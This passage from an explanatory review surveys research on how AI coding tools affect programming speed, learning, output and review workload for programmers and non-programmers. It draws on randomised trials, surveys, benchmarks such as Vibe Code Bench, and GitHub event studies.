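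Studies can get around the refusals by letting everybody use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same script, which gives an AI model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

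METR set the task, so participants couldn't hold tasks back, and nobody had to work by hand. But the figure compares two AI models and doesn't measure how fast either is compared with a person working alone, and Opus 4.6 may already have been much faster than such a person. The pilot also covers a single task whose result a computer can time, and AI agents can make quick progress when they can test each attempt themselves.

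### What programmers believe about their own speed

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to give up AI, but the answers can be badly wrong. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

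Speed and value can differ because people take on different work when some of it becomes quicker to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 156 hours, with 120 for the website and 36 for everything else. By this measure the academic is 3.9 times as fast, even if the website hardly matters.

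Respondents estimated a 1.3-times gain in value for March 2025, in the middle of the trial that measured a 19% slowdown. They were different people doing different work, so both results can be true. But the programmers in that trial also believed AI had made them faster, and their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points.

There are other reasons to doubt the survey's numbers. Only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

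Programmers don't always overestimate how much AI helps them. The freelancers in Peng and colleagues' experiment thought Copilot had made them 35% more productive, but it had cut their time by more than half. They did an unfamiliar assigned task with a clear finishing point and a payment for speed, whereas METR's programmers worked on projects they knew well. Self-reports seem a poor guide to the size of a gain in either setting, and METR's programmers also mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

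### Using AI while learning

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied what happens when programmers use AI on something they don't yet understand. They ran the trial for Anthropic, which sells its own coding agent. The 52 participants had to complete two short tasks with Trio, a set of ready-made Python components for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write full solutions to both tasks on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

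The group with AI scored 50% on the quiz and the group without it scored 67%, a statistically significant difference. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did, so the 35-minute limit may hide part of the time saved.

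Anthropic stressed that the results varied with how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, better learners may have been more likely to ask better questions.

Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether the gap would last. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat does, because agents require less thought from the user.

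In one of this trial's pilots, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment site and checked screen recordings to make sure the AI use had stopped.

### After the clock stops

Completing a task faster doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. Peng and colleagues timed people only until the code worked. METR also counted the time people spent revising code after a colleague's review, but not the reviewer's own time or any repairs made months later.

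Programmers spend only part of their week on coding tasks. If those tasks take up half the week and AI makes them 20% shorter, it frees a tenth of the week. These trials don't measure whether programmers use that time to build more features, attend meetings or finish work earlier.

Trials that assign tasks at random within a team can also miss the bottleneck in code review, which may appear only when everyone uses AI at once. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of this in records from 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, and the gains in coding didn't fully carry through to software output.

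Time-per-task trials can miss software that people build only because AI makes it easier. METR's programmers listed jobs that they were prepared to do by hand, and in the second trial they often left out jobs that they were unwilling to do without AI.

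## Experiments with people who do not program for a living

METR's programmers could have done every task by hand, so the useful question was how much time AI saved them. For a manager who can't program, the more useful questions are whether the software works at all and what the manager has to know to get it working. The experiments so far suggest that being able to describe what you want and notice when the result is wrong matters a good deal, and that knowing some computer science helps even when nobody looks at the code.

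### Consultants doing data science in 2024

In March and April 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a trial at the management consultancy BCG, described in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. They gave a randomly chosen half of the consultants who had signed up a short training session and access to ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-4. The other half learned to use Google and programmers' websites. Each consultant attempted two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each: cleaning and merging two sets of sales data in Python, checking statistical analyses, and building a model to predict football results. The researchers designed the tasks so that GPT-4 would get them wrong on its own. As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the same work without AI.

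The consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on the coding task, 20 higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction. On coding, they scored nearly as high as the data scientists. The table combines Wiles and colleagues' figures with those in BCG's own account.

| Coding score, as a share of the data scientists' average | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants who had never coded | 29% | 84% |
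| Consultants comfortable with coding | 44% | 95% |
| All consultants | 37% | 86% |

ChatGPT raised both groups' scores by more than 50 points and narrowed the gap between them only from 15 points to 11. These scores gave credit for each of ten steps. Of the 167 people with ChatGPT who submitted something for the coding task, five got it completely right, and nobody without ChatGPT did. The task was to name the five customers with the highest average costs in a given month, and someone could do most of the data cleaning correctly and still name the wrong five.

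BCG points out that its consultants often clean data in other programs, so they knew what a correct result should look like even though they couldn't write the Python. They don't seem to have learned much from the exercise. Those who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others on technical questions in a later quiz without it. They had also become worse at judging what ChatGPT could do. For each of four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, they rated its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the other group did.

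Only 487 of the 986 people who signed up finished both tasks. The two groups dropped out at similar rates, and the main results remained after the researchers adjusted for the difference. Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG at the time, and one of the other researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The tasks were also one-off analyses, whereas a tool for booking leave has to keep working when other people use it.

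People can be confident enough to build software without being able to check it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, a mix of people who can't code, novices and professionals. The three groups had broadly similar opinions of the quality of the code they got, although their ability to judge it differed greatly.

### Which skills help when the code is hidden

Thorgeirsson and colleagues studied what separates good vibe coders from bad ones. They recruited 100 students in Zurich who had all taken an introductory computer science course and used AI for programming. The students wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert and took short tests of computer science and general reasoning. They also worked on three small web applications by sending written requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, without seeing the code.

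One task was to copy an existing application and another was to add features to one. The third involved a toy application whose labels deliberately gave no clue to its purpose, so that the AI couldn't fill in the gaps from similar programs. In each task, students could explore a working sample but got no written specification, because they could have pasted one into the chat. One researcher scored every feature on a four-point scale without knowing whose work it was.

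The average score was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best student got 0.83. The researchers had made the sample applications with the same tool, so the AI could build them. The students' requests and the time limit probably explain most of the shortfall, and several students ran out of time when they were close to a correct solution.

| Skill | Correlation with vibe-coding score | After allowing for general reasoning |
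|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| General reasoning | 0.35 | |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. A correlation of 0.39 means that students one standard deviation above average in computer science, ahead of roughly five-sixths of the group, scored about 0.07 higher than average on the vibe-coding tasks. Computer science and writing together accounted for about 21% of the variation in scores, with computer science contributing about twice as much as writing. Most of the variation came from other things, which may include luck in how the AI responded.

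The reasoning test was short and not very reliable, so controlling for it probably removes only part of the effect of general ability, and the true figure for computer science may be somewhat below 0.28. The study also can't show that taking a computer science course would make anyone better at vibe coding, since students who enjoy the subject may differ in other ways.

Computer science helped even when students couldn't read or edit the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that it may teach people to break a problem into parts, or give them the vocabulary to describe one precisely. BCG came to a similar view after finding that consultants with moderate coding experience did 10 to 20 points better with ChatGPT on all three tasks, including the one with no coding.

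Writing skill seems to help because it leads to better prompts. Students who wrote better essays also tended to write better prompts. An expert graded the prompts for clarity and coherence without seeing the applications, and these grades had a correlation of 0.48 with the vibe-coding scores. Students who used AI models more frequently tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.26). The researchers wonder whether using AI weakens people's writing or whether weaker writers use it more.

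The students were younger and had more technical training than most office managers, and they had a finished application in front of them to describe. The manager in the leave example first has to work out what the tool should do, which is much of what Brooks called the essential work. The study therefore probably understates how much the ability to specify a tool matters outside the laboratory.

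Another small study, *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compared games people made with a coding agent to games the agent made alone. Thirteen computer science undergraduates made 22 browser games with the agent. The agent then made games from the same descriptions without a person, once from a single request and once with seven further rounds in which it followed its own suggestions. Nearly all the games matched their descriptions, but the students' games scored higher for enjoyment, creativity and style, which suggests that people contributed taste and judgment as well as instructions. The evidence is weak because two of the researchers did the scoring and often disagreed with each other.

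### The field experiment in India

A much larger experiment took place in August 2026 at an Indian IT services and consulting firm. Bennett and colleagues (2026), based at Stanford University, described it in a public trial registry under the title *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. They have posted no results there, so only the design and predictions are available.

The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees to work without AI, with a weaker AI or with a stronger one, and expected about 5,000 people to turn up. Both AI groups used GitHub Copilot. The weaker version offered only Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, and the stronger one also offered the larger Sonnet and Opus models.

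| Employees | No AI | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical experts and leaders | 307 | 614 | 616 |
| Developers | 542 | 1,084 | 1,087 |
| Non-coders | 0 | 1,279 | 1,277 |

The 2,556 non-coders work in areas such as sales and marketing. Like the other participants, they had two sessions of three and a half hours, with seven programming tasks in each. The tasks involved adding features to a document-management application that the firm had never published, so its code could not have been in any AI model's training data. Hidden tests graded the work, and participants saw only how many tests their code had passed.

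In one session, participants got the tasks as formal specifications listing every rule. In the other, they got an interview transcript in which someone without technical training explained what was needed. Both versions contained everything required to pass the tests, but with the transcript, participants had to find the rules and state them precisely. This is close to the difficulty von Hippel described, except that the manager's knowledge was already written down.

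Bennett and colleagues predict that AI will raise scores, and that the stronger AI will raise them more. They expect a smaller gain when the requirements come as an interview. They also expect AI to help people more if they have more coding knowledge, work experience, coding practice, familiarity with AI, reasoning ability or working memory. They predict that the gain from AI will depend more on reasoning and memory than on coding knowledge and experience. In the Zurich study, computer science and reasoning mattered about equally, but everyone had AI, so the study couldn't measure the gain from it.

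The non-coders had no group without AI because the researchers thought it unfair to make people program with no help or training. The analysis will instead assume that they would have scored zero unaided. If they average 40% with the stronger AI, the estimated gain from AI would be 40 points, but if they could have scored 10% unaided, the true gain would be 30. BCG's consultants who had never coded reached 29% of the benchmark without AI, although they got credit for simple early steps. Passing a test of a new feature in a large application is harder, so the true unaided score may be close to zero. The comparison between the stronger and weaker AI doesn't depend on this assumption.

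Bennett and colleagues' score counts unfinished work as zero, so it includes everyone who took part. This avoids a weakness of Peng and colleagues' trial, which compared only the people who finished. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a trial where 100 product designers and product managers reproduced set designs, some of them using Figma Make, which turns written requests into designs. The tool changed how likely people were to finish, particularly among product managers on the last task.

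The researchers will also run the same AI models on every task with no person involved. If non-coders average 40% and the model alone gets 38%, the people have added very little. The researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the formal specification. This leaves room for people to contribute, but it also excludes the jobs for which a non-coder would need the least skill. A manager making a leave tool also wouldn't have ready-made tests to show how many rules the tool got right.

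### What AI models build without a person

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models build whole web applications by themselves. It contains 100 written specifications, half of them reserved for the published scores. The applications include personal tools such as a habit tracker, products a new business might sell, and company tools such as one for approving purchases. A model gets a description in non-technical language and up to five hours to build the application. An AI agent then clicks through the result as a user would, for example by creating an account, writing a post and signing out. The agent agreed with human testers on about 86% of steps.

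The best model scored 62% in the March 2026 paper, and by October leading models were scoring about 86% to 92%. At that time, a model passed a test if at least 90% of the test's steps worked. *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), released by Vals AI, the company that runs the benchmark, began requiring every step to work in November. Vals AI also added a second AI model to discard failures caused by the testing agent. It regraded the applications that the models had already built, and all the scores fell. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 83.5%, and took about 41 minutes and $22 per application.

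Vals AI's score is the average percentage of tests that each application passes, so a score of 83.5% does not mean that 83.5% of the applications are finished. A model that builds ten applications with ten tests each could score 80% because eight pass every test and two fail every test, or because all ten fail two tests. In the second case, the user has no finished application. Malo and colleagues also warn that the scores measure tested functions, not complete applications.

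The two measures can differ widely. In the March paper, the five best models averaged between 51% and 62%, but only 8.8% of their applications passed every test, and 12.8% passed none. With an average pass rate of 84% on ten tests, 17% of applications would pass all ten if each test passed or failed independently, and 84% would if every application passed either all the tests or none. Real results probably fall between these figures, because failures tend to come together. For example, a broken log-in page causes every test that starts with logging in to fail.

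*ViBench* (2026), a separate benchmark of whole applications, reports complete failure rates of up to 40% for some open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) that do well on ordinary coding benchmarks. Scores on Vibe Code Bench have risen a lot since March, but Vals AI still finds that no model consistently builds applications that pass every test.

Scores also differed between kinds of software. In March, the best model scored 77% on personal applications and 52% on company tools, which often need several types of user with different permissions. It scored 71% on applications that used no outside services and 30% on those that needed both e-mail and payments, though there were only seven of the latter. When an application started but failed a test, the most common reason across all the models was a missing requested feature, in 47% of cases. Another 20% of cases were problems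 with signing up, logging in or getting the right role. A leave tool is closer to the company tools, because it needs separate views for employees and managers.

A non-programmer could get worse or better results than these scores suggest. Professional product managers and engineers checked that the specifications contained everything the tests required, and a manager's first description of a leave tool probably wouldn't be as complete. But the models had only one chance, while a manager who finds something missing can ask for it.

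Asking an AI to change software can also break it. *FlowCheck* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable to build four applications, including a shop and a workshop scheduler. Each system received the same prompts in four stages: build the application, add a feature, reorganise the code, and change a feature. The researchers checked the result of every stage against expectations they had written beforehand. They found 23 different failures, with at least one in every application and every system. Most people don't write down what to expect before asking an AI for a small change to a tool, so they may not know what to check.

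## Coding records of developers before and after they adopt AI

Trials of AI coding tools have become harder to run because, as METR found, many programmers now refuse to do half their work without AI. GitHub's records are another source of evidence. They show who made each commit and when, for millions of people over many years, and collecting them doesn't require anyone to stop using AI. But developers choose when to start using AI, and people often pick up a new tool just as they get busy. Someone who installs a coding agent in the first week of a new project would have written more code that month anyway.

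### Matching each adopter with a developer from a year earlier

Demirer and colleagues addressed this problem with a matched event study. They tracked each adopter's weekly output from 11 weeks before the developer first used an AI tool (the "event") to 30 weeks after. They paired each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of the tools and had opened a pull request on the same date, or in the same week, one year earlier. Among the eligible developers, they picked the one with the most similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks.

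The study matched AI adopters with developers from a year earlier because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would hide part of its effect. By 2025, developers who really did avoid AI may also have been unusually inactive. With this comparison, however, anything else that made developers busier in 2025 than in 2024 looks like an effect of AI.

If an adopter goes from 4 commits a week to 9 (up 125%) while the partner goes from 4 to 5 (up 25%), the estimated effect for the pair is the difference, 100 percentage points. The published results average these differences, counting every adopter equally. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. The results therefore describe the typical adopter, and total output may have grown by much less.

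### Gains from three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues identified autocomplete users from Copilot subscriptions in 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. They identified Claude Code users by CLAUDE.md, a settings file that developers save in their projects. Unattended agents are easier to identify because they open pull requests under their own name or with a recognisable label. Most people who used unattended agents also used supervised ones, so the researchers counted pull requests opened by the unattended agents as unattended work and everything else as supervised.

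The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last two columns cover products without AI features, which the researchers included as a check.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents | GitHub Pro (no AI) | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +179% | +183% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +26% | +68% |
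| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +14% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | −23% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +8% | +12% |

Adding up the gains in commits gives the study's headline figures of about 40% for autocomplete, 140% with supervised agents as well, and 180% with all three stages. No group of developers went through all three, because the first gain comes from people who subscribed in 2022 and the others come from people who adopted agents in 2025. If the 2025 adopters already had autocomplete, multiplying the gains would make more sense, and gives about 230%.

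The gains shrink at each step from code to finished software, as the bottleneck model predicts, except that unattended agents increase pull requests more than commits. Releases rose 20% overall, but 29% for Claude Code and about zero for Codex and GitHub's supervised agent. Claude Code's adopters may have been more skilled, and the study can't separate the quality of a tool from the skill of its users.

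The release figures cover a minority of adopters, including 3,522 of about 14,000 autocomplete users. A percentage gain needs a starting level above zero, so the researchers had to drop anyone who hadn't published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption, including people who used an agent to publish their first program. All adopters also needed at least one commit 11 weeks or more before they adopted the tool, which excludes people who came to GitHub because of AI. The study therefore measures what AI does for established developers, and can't show how many new ones it creates.

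### How much of the gain is just a busy spell

GitHub Pro is a paid subscription that had no AI features, and Docker is a program that packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer. Developers' activity also jumped when they adopted these tools, as would be expected if people take up new tools when they are busy. Commits rose by 137% in the first week of a GitHub Pro subscription and by 413% in the first week of using Docker. Within a few weeks most of the rise had gone, leaving an increase of 14% for GitHub Pro, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 23% for Docker.

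Docker probably makes developers somewhat more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat the 23% estimate for Docker as the most that busy spells could add to the AI results. Subtracting it from the 109% for supervised agents leaves 86%, which is reasonable evidence of a large effect on commits. However, people starting an ambitious new project may be more likely to install a coding agent than Docker, which would make the bias larger for agents.

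The check is much less reassuring for the other rows of the table. Lines of code rose by about 180% among users of each of the two products without AI, close to autocomplete's 228%. For releases, autocomplete's 10% is no better than Docker's 12%, and the 20% for supervised agents is only eight points higher than Docker's. This also affects the bottleneck model, whose fitted values start from the 228%. If much of that figure comes from busy spells, autocomplete produced far less extra code, and the loss between writing code and releasing software was smaller than it looks.

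Demirer and colleagues also compare their 36% gain from autocomplete with the 26% that Cui and colleagues measured in randomised trials. However, the 36% refers to commits and the 26% to pull requests. The trials found a 13.6% gain in commits, and Demirer and colleagues found an 11% gain in pull requests in their matched study. The estimates are close enough to suggest that autocomplete had a real effect, but the trials were too imprecise to confirm its size.

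The records cover only public projects. Using GitHub's internal data for November 2025, the researchers found that their method had identified 24% of the people using GitHub's unattended agent. The rest used it only on private code. Among the people identified, 73% of their use was public. So company developers who work only on private code are mostly missing from the records.

The gains may have grown since the study, because they seem to depend on the underlying AI model. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect fell and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. There was no such rise among early users of autocomplete, whose model didn't change during the study.

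### A classifier for AI-written Python

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026, *Science*) trained a classifier to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a function, a short block of code that does one job. Their human examples were mostly functions written in 2018, before AI could write good code. To get comparable AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The two functions in each pair did the same job, so the classifier had to learn differences in style. Given a random AI-written function and a random human-written one, it rates the first as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

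They then applied it to 5 million Python functions from more than 30 million commits to open-source projects. At the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of the functions by US developers, compared with 23% to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India. The shares in Russia and China were lower still. Men and women used AI about equally. People who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, while the longest-standing users used it for 27%.

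To estimate the effect on output, Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer's commits across quarters, adjusting for changes that affected all developers. Moving from no AI to 29% AI-written code was associated with 3.6% more commits. Developers also used 2.7% more new combinations of libraries (ready-made code components), so AI may have helped them try unfamiliar kinds of work.

The 3.6% gain is far smaller than the 36% for autocomplete, partly because it describes a move to 29% AI-written code, while the matched study measures everything that changes after adoption. Daniotti and colleagues rescaled the results of several experiments to the same level of AI use and got gains of 6% to 16%, still larger than their own. They think classification errors explain some of the gap. If the classifier sometimes mistakes a developer's own code for AI's, some quarters with little AI use look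 like quarters with a lot, and the measured difference in output shrinks.

Daniotti and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 preprint that they had not designed the study mainly to identify cause and effect. A developer with an easy, repetitive project might both use more AI and make more commits. They did find that before AI coding tools existed, when any code the classifier labelled as AI-written had to be a mistake, the labels didn't predict developers' output.

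The preprint estimated a 2.4% gain in commits and suggested that heavier use by less experienced programmers would, other things equal, narrow the gap between them and senior ones. The published version, which estimated the effects separately for the two groups, found nearly the opposite. Senior developers made 6.2% more commits at a 29% rate of AI use, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain, although they used AI more.

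### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, whose customers included other businesses, paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

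The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Estimates of how much of this increase was due to AI depend on what the developers are compared with.

| Method | Pull requests per developer, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Raw rise, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 times |
| Each developer's own change, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 times |
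| The same, after removing changes common to everyone in each month | 1.46 times |
| Average over all the months since each developer adopted AI | 1.42 times |
| The same, after removing common monthly changes | 1.22 times |
| Average, compared only with colleagues who had not yet adopted | 1.14 to 1.18 times |

The first three rows describe the end of the period, while the others average in the early months, when gains were smaller. The two estimates in the last row aren't statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues prefer 1.46, arguing that the lowest estimates attribute too much of the steep rise in early 2026 to the calendar. That rise is hard to attribute to any cause because people were using AI more heavily just as better models came out.

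The 1.46 figure combines a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI with a further gain that grows with the amount of AI-written code the developer has already produced. Causation could run the other way for the second part, since people who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written code. A test of whether new models were responsible was inconclusive, because an invented release date in August 2025, a month with no release, showed as large an effect as the real ones. The pattern among Claude Code's early adopters suggests that better models were at least partly responsible.

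The company's developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. But size is a weak test of this, because coding agents tend to write longer code for the same job. New features per developer roughly doubled. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, faster than features, but without the company's bug reports, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

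AI's effect also varied with the age of the code. Developers' output rose by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller rise could be chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause. Still, the pattern fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large projects they had worked on for years.

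The extra code created much more work for reviewers. The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company filled the gap largely with AI reviewers, which checked 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar ones by the same author.

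The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But developers usually undo a change when something visibly breaks. A design that makes the next change harder, or a security hole that nobody has found, wouldn't show up in this measure.

The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, or from less than $2 to roughly $19 per pull request. These amounts are small next to an engineer's salary, but they exclude spending on Cursor and the cost of reviewers' time. He and colleagues consider the company close to a best case and suggest treating its results as an upper bound for the industry.

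### Copilot in open-source projects

Open-source projects depend mostly on volunteers, not on employees whom managers can assign to review code, so AI might change who takes part as well as how much they write. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, studied 7,637 open-source projects in 2021 and 2022. GitHub told them what proportion of each project's contributors used Copilot. For each project with Copilot users, they estimated what would have happened without the tool, using projects whose developers worked in code editors that Copilot didn't support.

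Merged pull requests rose by 5.9% in projects that used Copilot. The number of people contributing code rose by 3.4% and the number of pull requests per contributor by 2.1%, so more than half of the gain came from having more contributors. This is one of the few signs in coding records that AI brings more people into building software, although the additional contributors could already work on a serious project.

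Pull requests also took 8% longer to merge, and people wrote 6.5% more comments on each. Song and colleagues think AI encouraged more people to join the discussion, and that some newcomers' code needed more explanation. Neglect doesn't explain the delay, since senior project members were reviewing more than before. The net effect was still positive, because projects merged 4.1% more pull requests within three days. Bug reports rose in total but not per pull request.

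Core developers, who run a project and can approve changes, gained more than occasional contributors did. Their share of merged pull requests rose by 5.4 percentage points. The time needed to merge occasional contributors' work also rose relative to the project's average.

### Whether beginners or experts gain more

These studies seem to conflict on who benefits. Demirer and colleagues found the largest gains among the least active developers, while Daniotti and colleagues found no gains among people early in their careers.

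| Study | How it sorts developers | Lower group | Upper group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete | Commits before adoption, lowest and highest quarter | +85% | +21% |
| Demirer and colleagues, supervised agents | The same | +217% | +62% |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Early-career and senior | No clear gain | +6.2% |
| He and colleagues | Job level, excluding managers | +27% | +38% to +42% |
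| Song and colleagues | Occasional and core contributors | Smaller gain | Larger gain |

Differences in the tools can't explain the conflict. Daniotti and colleagues' data end in 2024, before agents spread, but Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern with autocomplete in 2022 as with agents in 2025. In the Microsoft trial of 2022 and 2023, less experienced programmers also gained more from Copilot than experienced ones.

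Low starting points explain part of the difference in percentage gains. The least active quarter of autocomplete users averaged 0.9 commits a week, so their 85% gain is less than one extra commit a week. The most active quarter averaged 24.4, so their 21% gain is about five. One new hobby project can double the output of somebody who rarely commits, so busy spells probably inflate the least active group's figure most. But Daniotti and colleagues also report percentages, so small starting numbers don't explain why early-career developers showed no gain.

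The difference between the two studies' definitions matters more. An engineer with twenty years' experience who works on private code and makes one public commit a week counts as inactive in the matched study and would count as senior in the other. A student who commits homework every day could count as active in the first and early-career in the second. Both results can be true if AI helps most when people know how to program but haven't done much of it lately.

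Managers at the company He and colleagues studied fit this description, and they had the largest gain of any group, 86%. But there were only 42 of them, and many had written little code before, so a large percentage gain was again easy to reach. The differences among the other job levels were small enough to be due to chance.

Beginners also differ between the studies. Microsoft's less experienced staff had passed its hiring process, while an early-career user on GitHub may still be learning Python. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI's code and spot its mistakes. Their early-career result could also partly reflect measurement error. If a newcomer writes ten functions in a quarter, mislabelling one of them changes the estimated share of AI code by ten percentage points, and errors of that size could hide a modest gain.

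The best test would be to sort the same developers by years of experience and by recent activity, and check which predicts the gain from AI. On present evidence, experience seems to help, and developers with little recent activity have more room for a large percentage gain.

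## Who uses AI to build software, and with what success

Demirer and colleagues could study only people who were already making commits, and they left out anyone who builds with Replit or Lovable. The companies that sell AI tools know more about newcomers because they have records of what users ask for and can survey them. But they also have products to promote, and most publish little beyond a few flattering totals.

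The most detailed study from such a company is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It includes only sessions where a person exchanged messages with the agent in a terminal (a window for typed commands), on the Claude website or in the desktop app. It excludes use through other companies' code editors and automated use, in which a program sends the agent its instructions.

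### What people decide and what the agent decides

Claude Sonnet 4.6, another Anthropic model, read each transcript and classified the kind of work, the user's likely occupation, how well the user knew the task, and whether the session succeeded. To protect users' privacy, the researchers saw only totals across many users.

About 56% of the Claude Code sessions were for writing, fixing or testing code, or for managing other agents that did so. In the rest, people ran existing software, planned changes, analysed data or wrote documents. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months, while the share spent on data analysis and writing documents doubled to about 20%.

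The model also listed the main decisions in each session and credited each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions covered details such as which files to change and which programming language to use. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For the leave tool, a manager would typically decide whether staff can cancel approved leave, and Claude would decide how to store the cancellation. But Claude still made about 30% of the planning decisions, and a manager who never thinks about cancellations may not notice that Claude has decided whether to allow them.

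### Occupation and knowledge of the task

The model inferred each person's occupation from clues such as file names, vocabulary, and documents like contracts or clinical data. Anthropic told it not to treat coding itself as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts would count as a lawyer. The model found enough clues in about 70% of sessions. Software and data jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance.

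The model separately rated users' expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. The ratings depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert because they know which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce and spot the month-end case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner.

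Anthropic's strictest measure, "verified success", counts a session only if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and found at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. Many sessions without such a sign may have gone well, so a rate of 34% doesn't mean that the other 66% failed.

| Users | Verified success | At least partial success |
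|---|---|---|
| Software occupations, sessions that changed code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations, sessions that changed code | 29% | 88% |
| Novices at the task, all kinds of session | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate users or better, all kinds of session | 28% to 33% | 91% to 92% |

Success rates differ by five percentage points between occupations, while novices succeed about half as often as everyone else. Most of the benefit of expertise comes from moving from novice to intermediate, and experts do only slightly better than intermediate users. A lawyer, unlike a programmer who has never read a contract, can tell Claude which clauses a contract needs and notice when the script misses one.

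Novices also did worse when sessions ran into errors or failed tests. Of these sessions, 19% of novices' ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's. Verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Experts' troubled sessions also involved more valuable work, which suggests that novices were getting stuck on routine problems.

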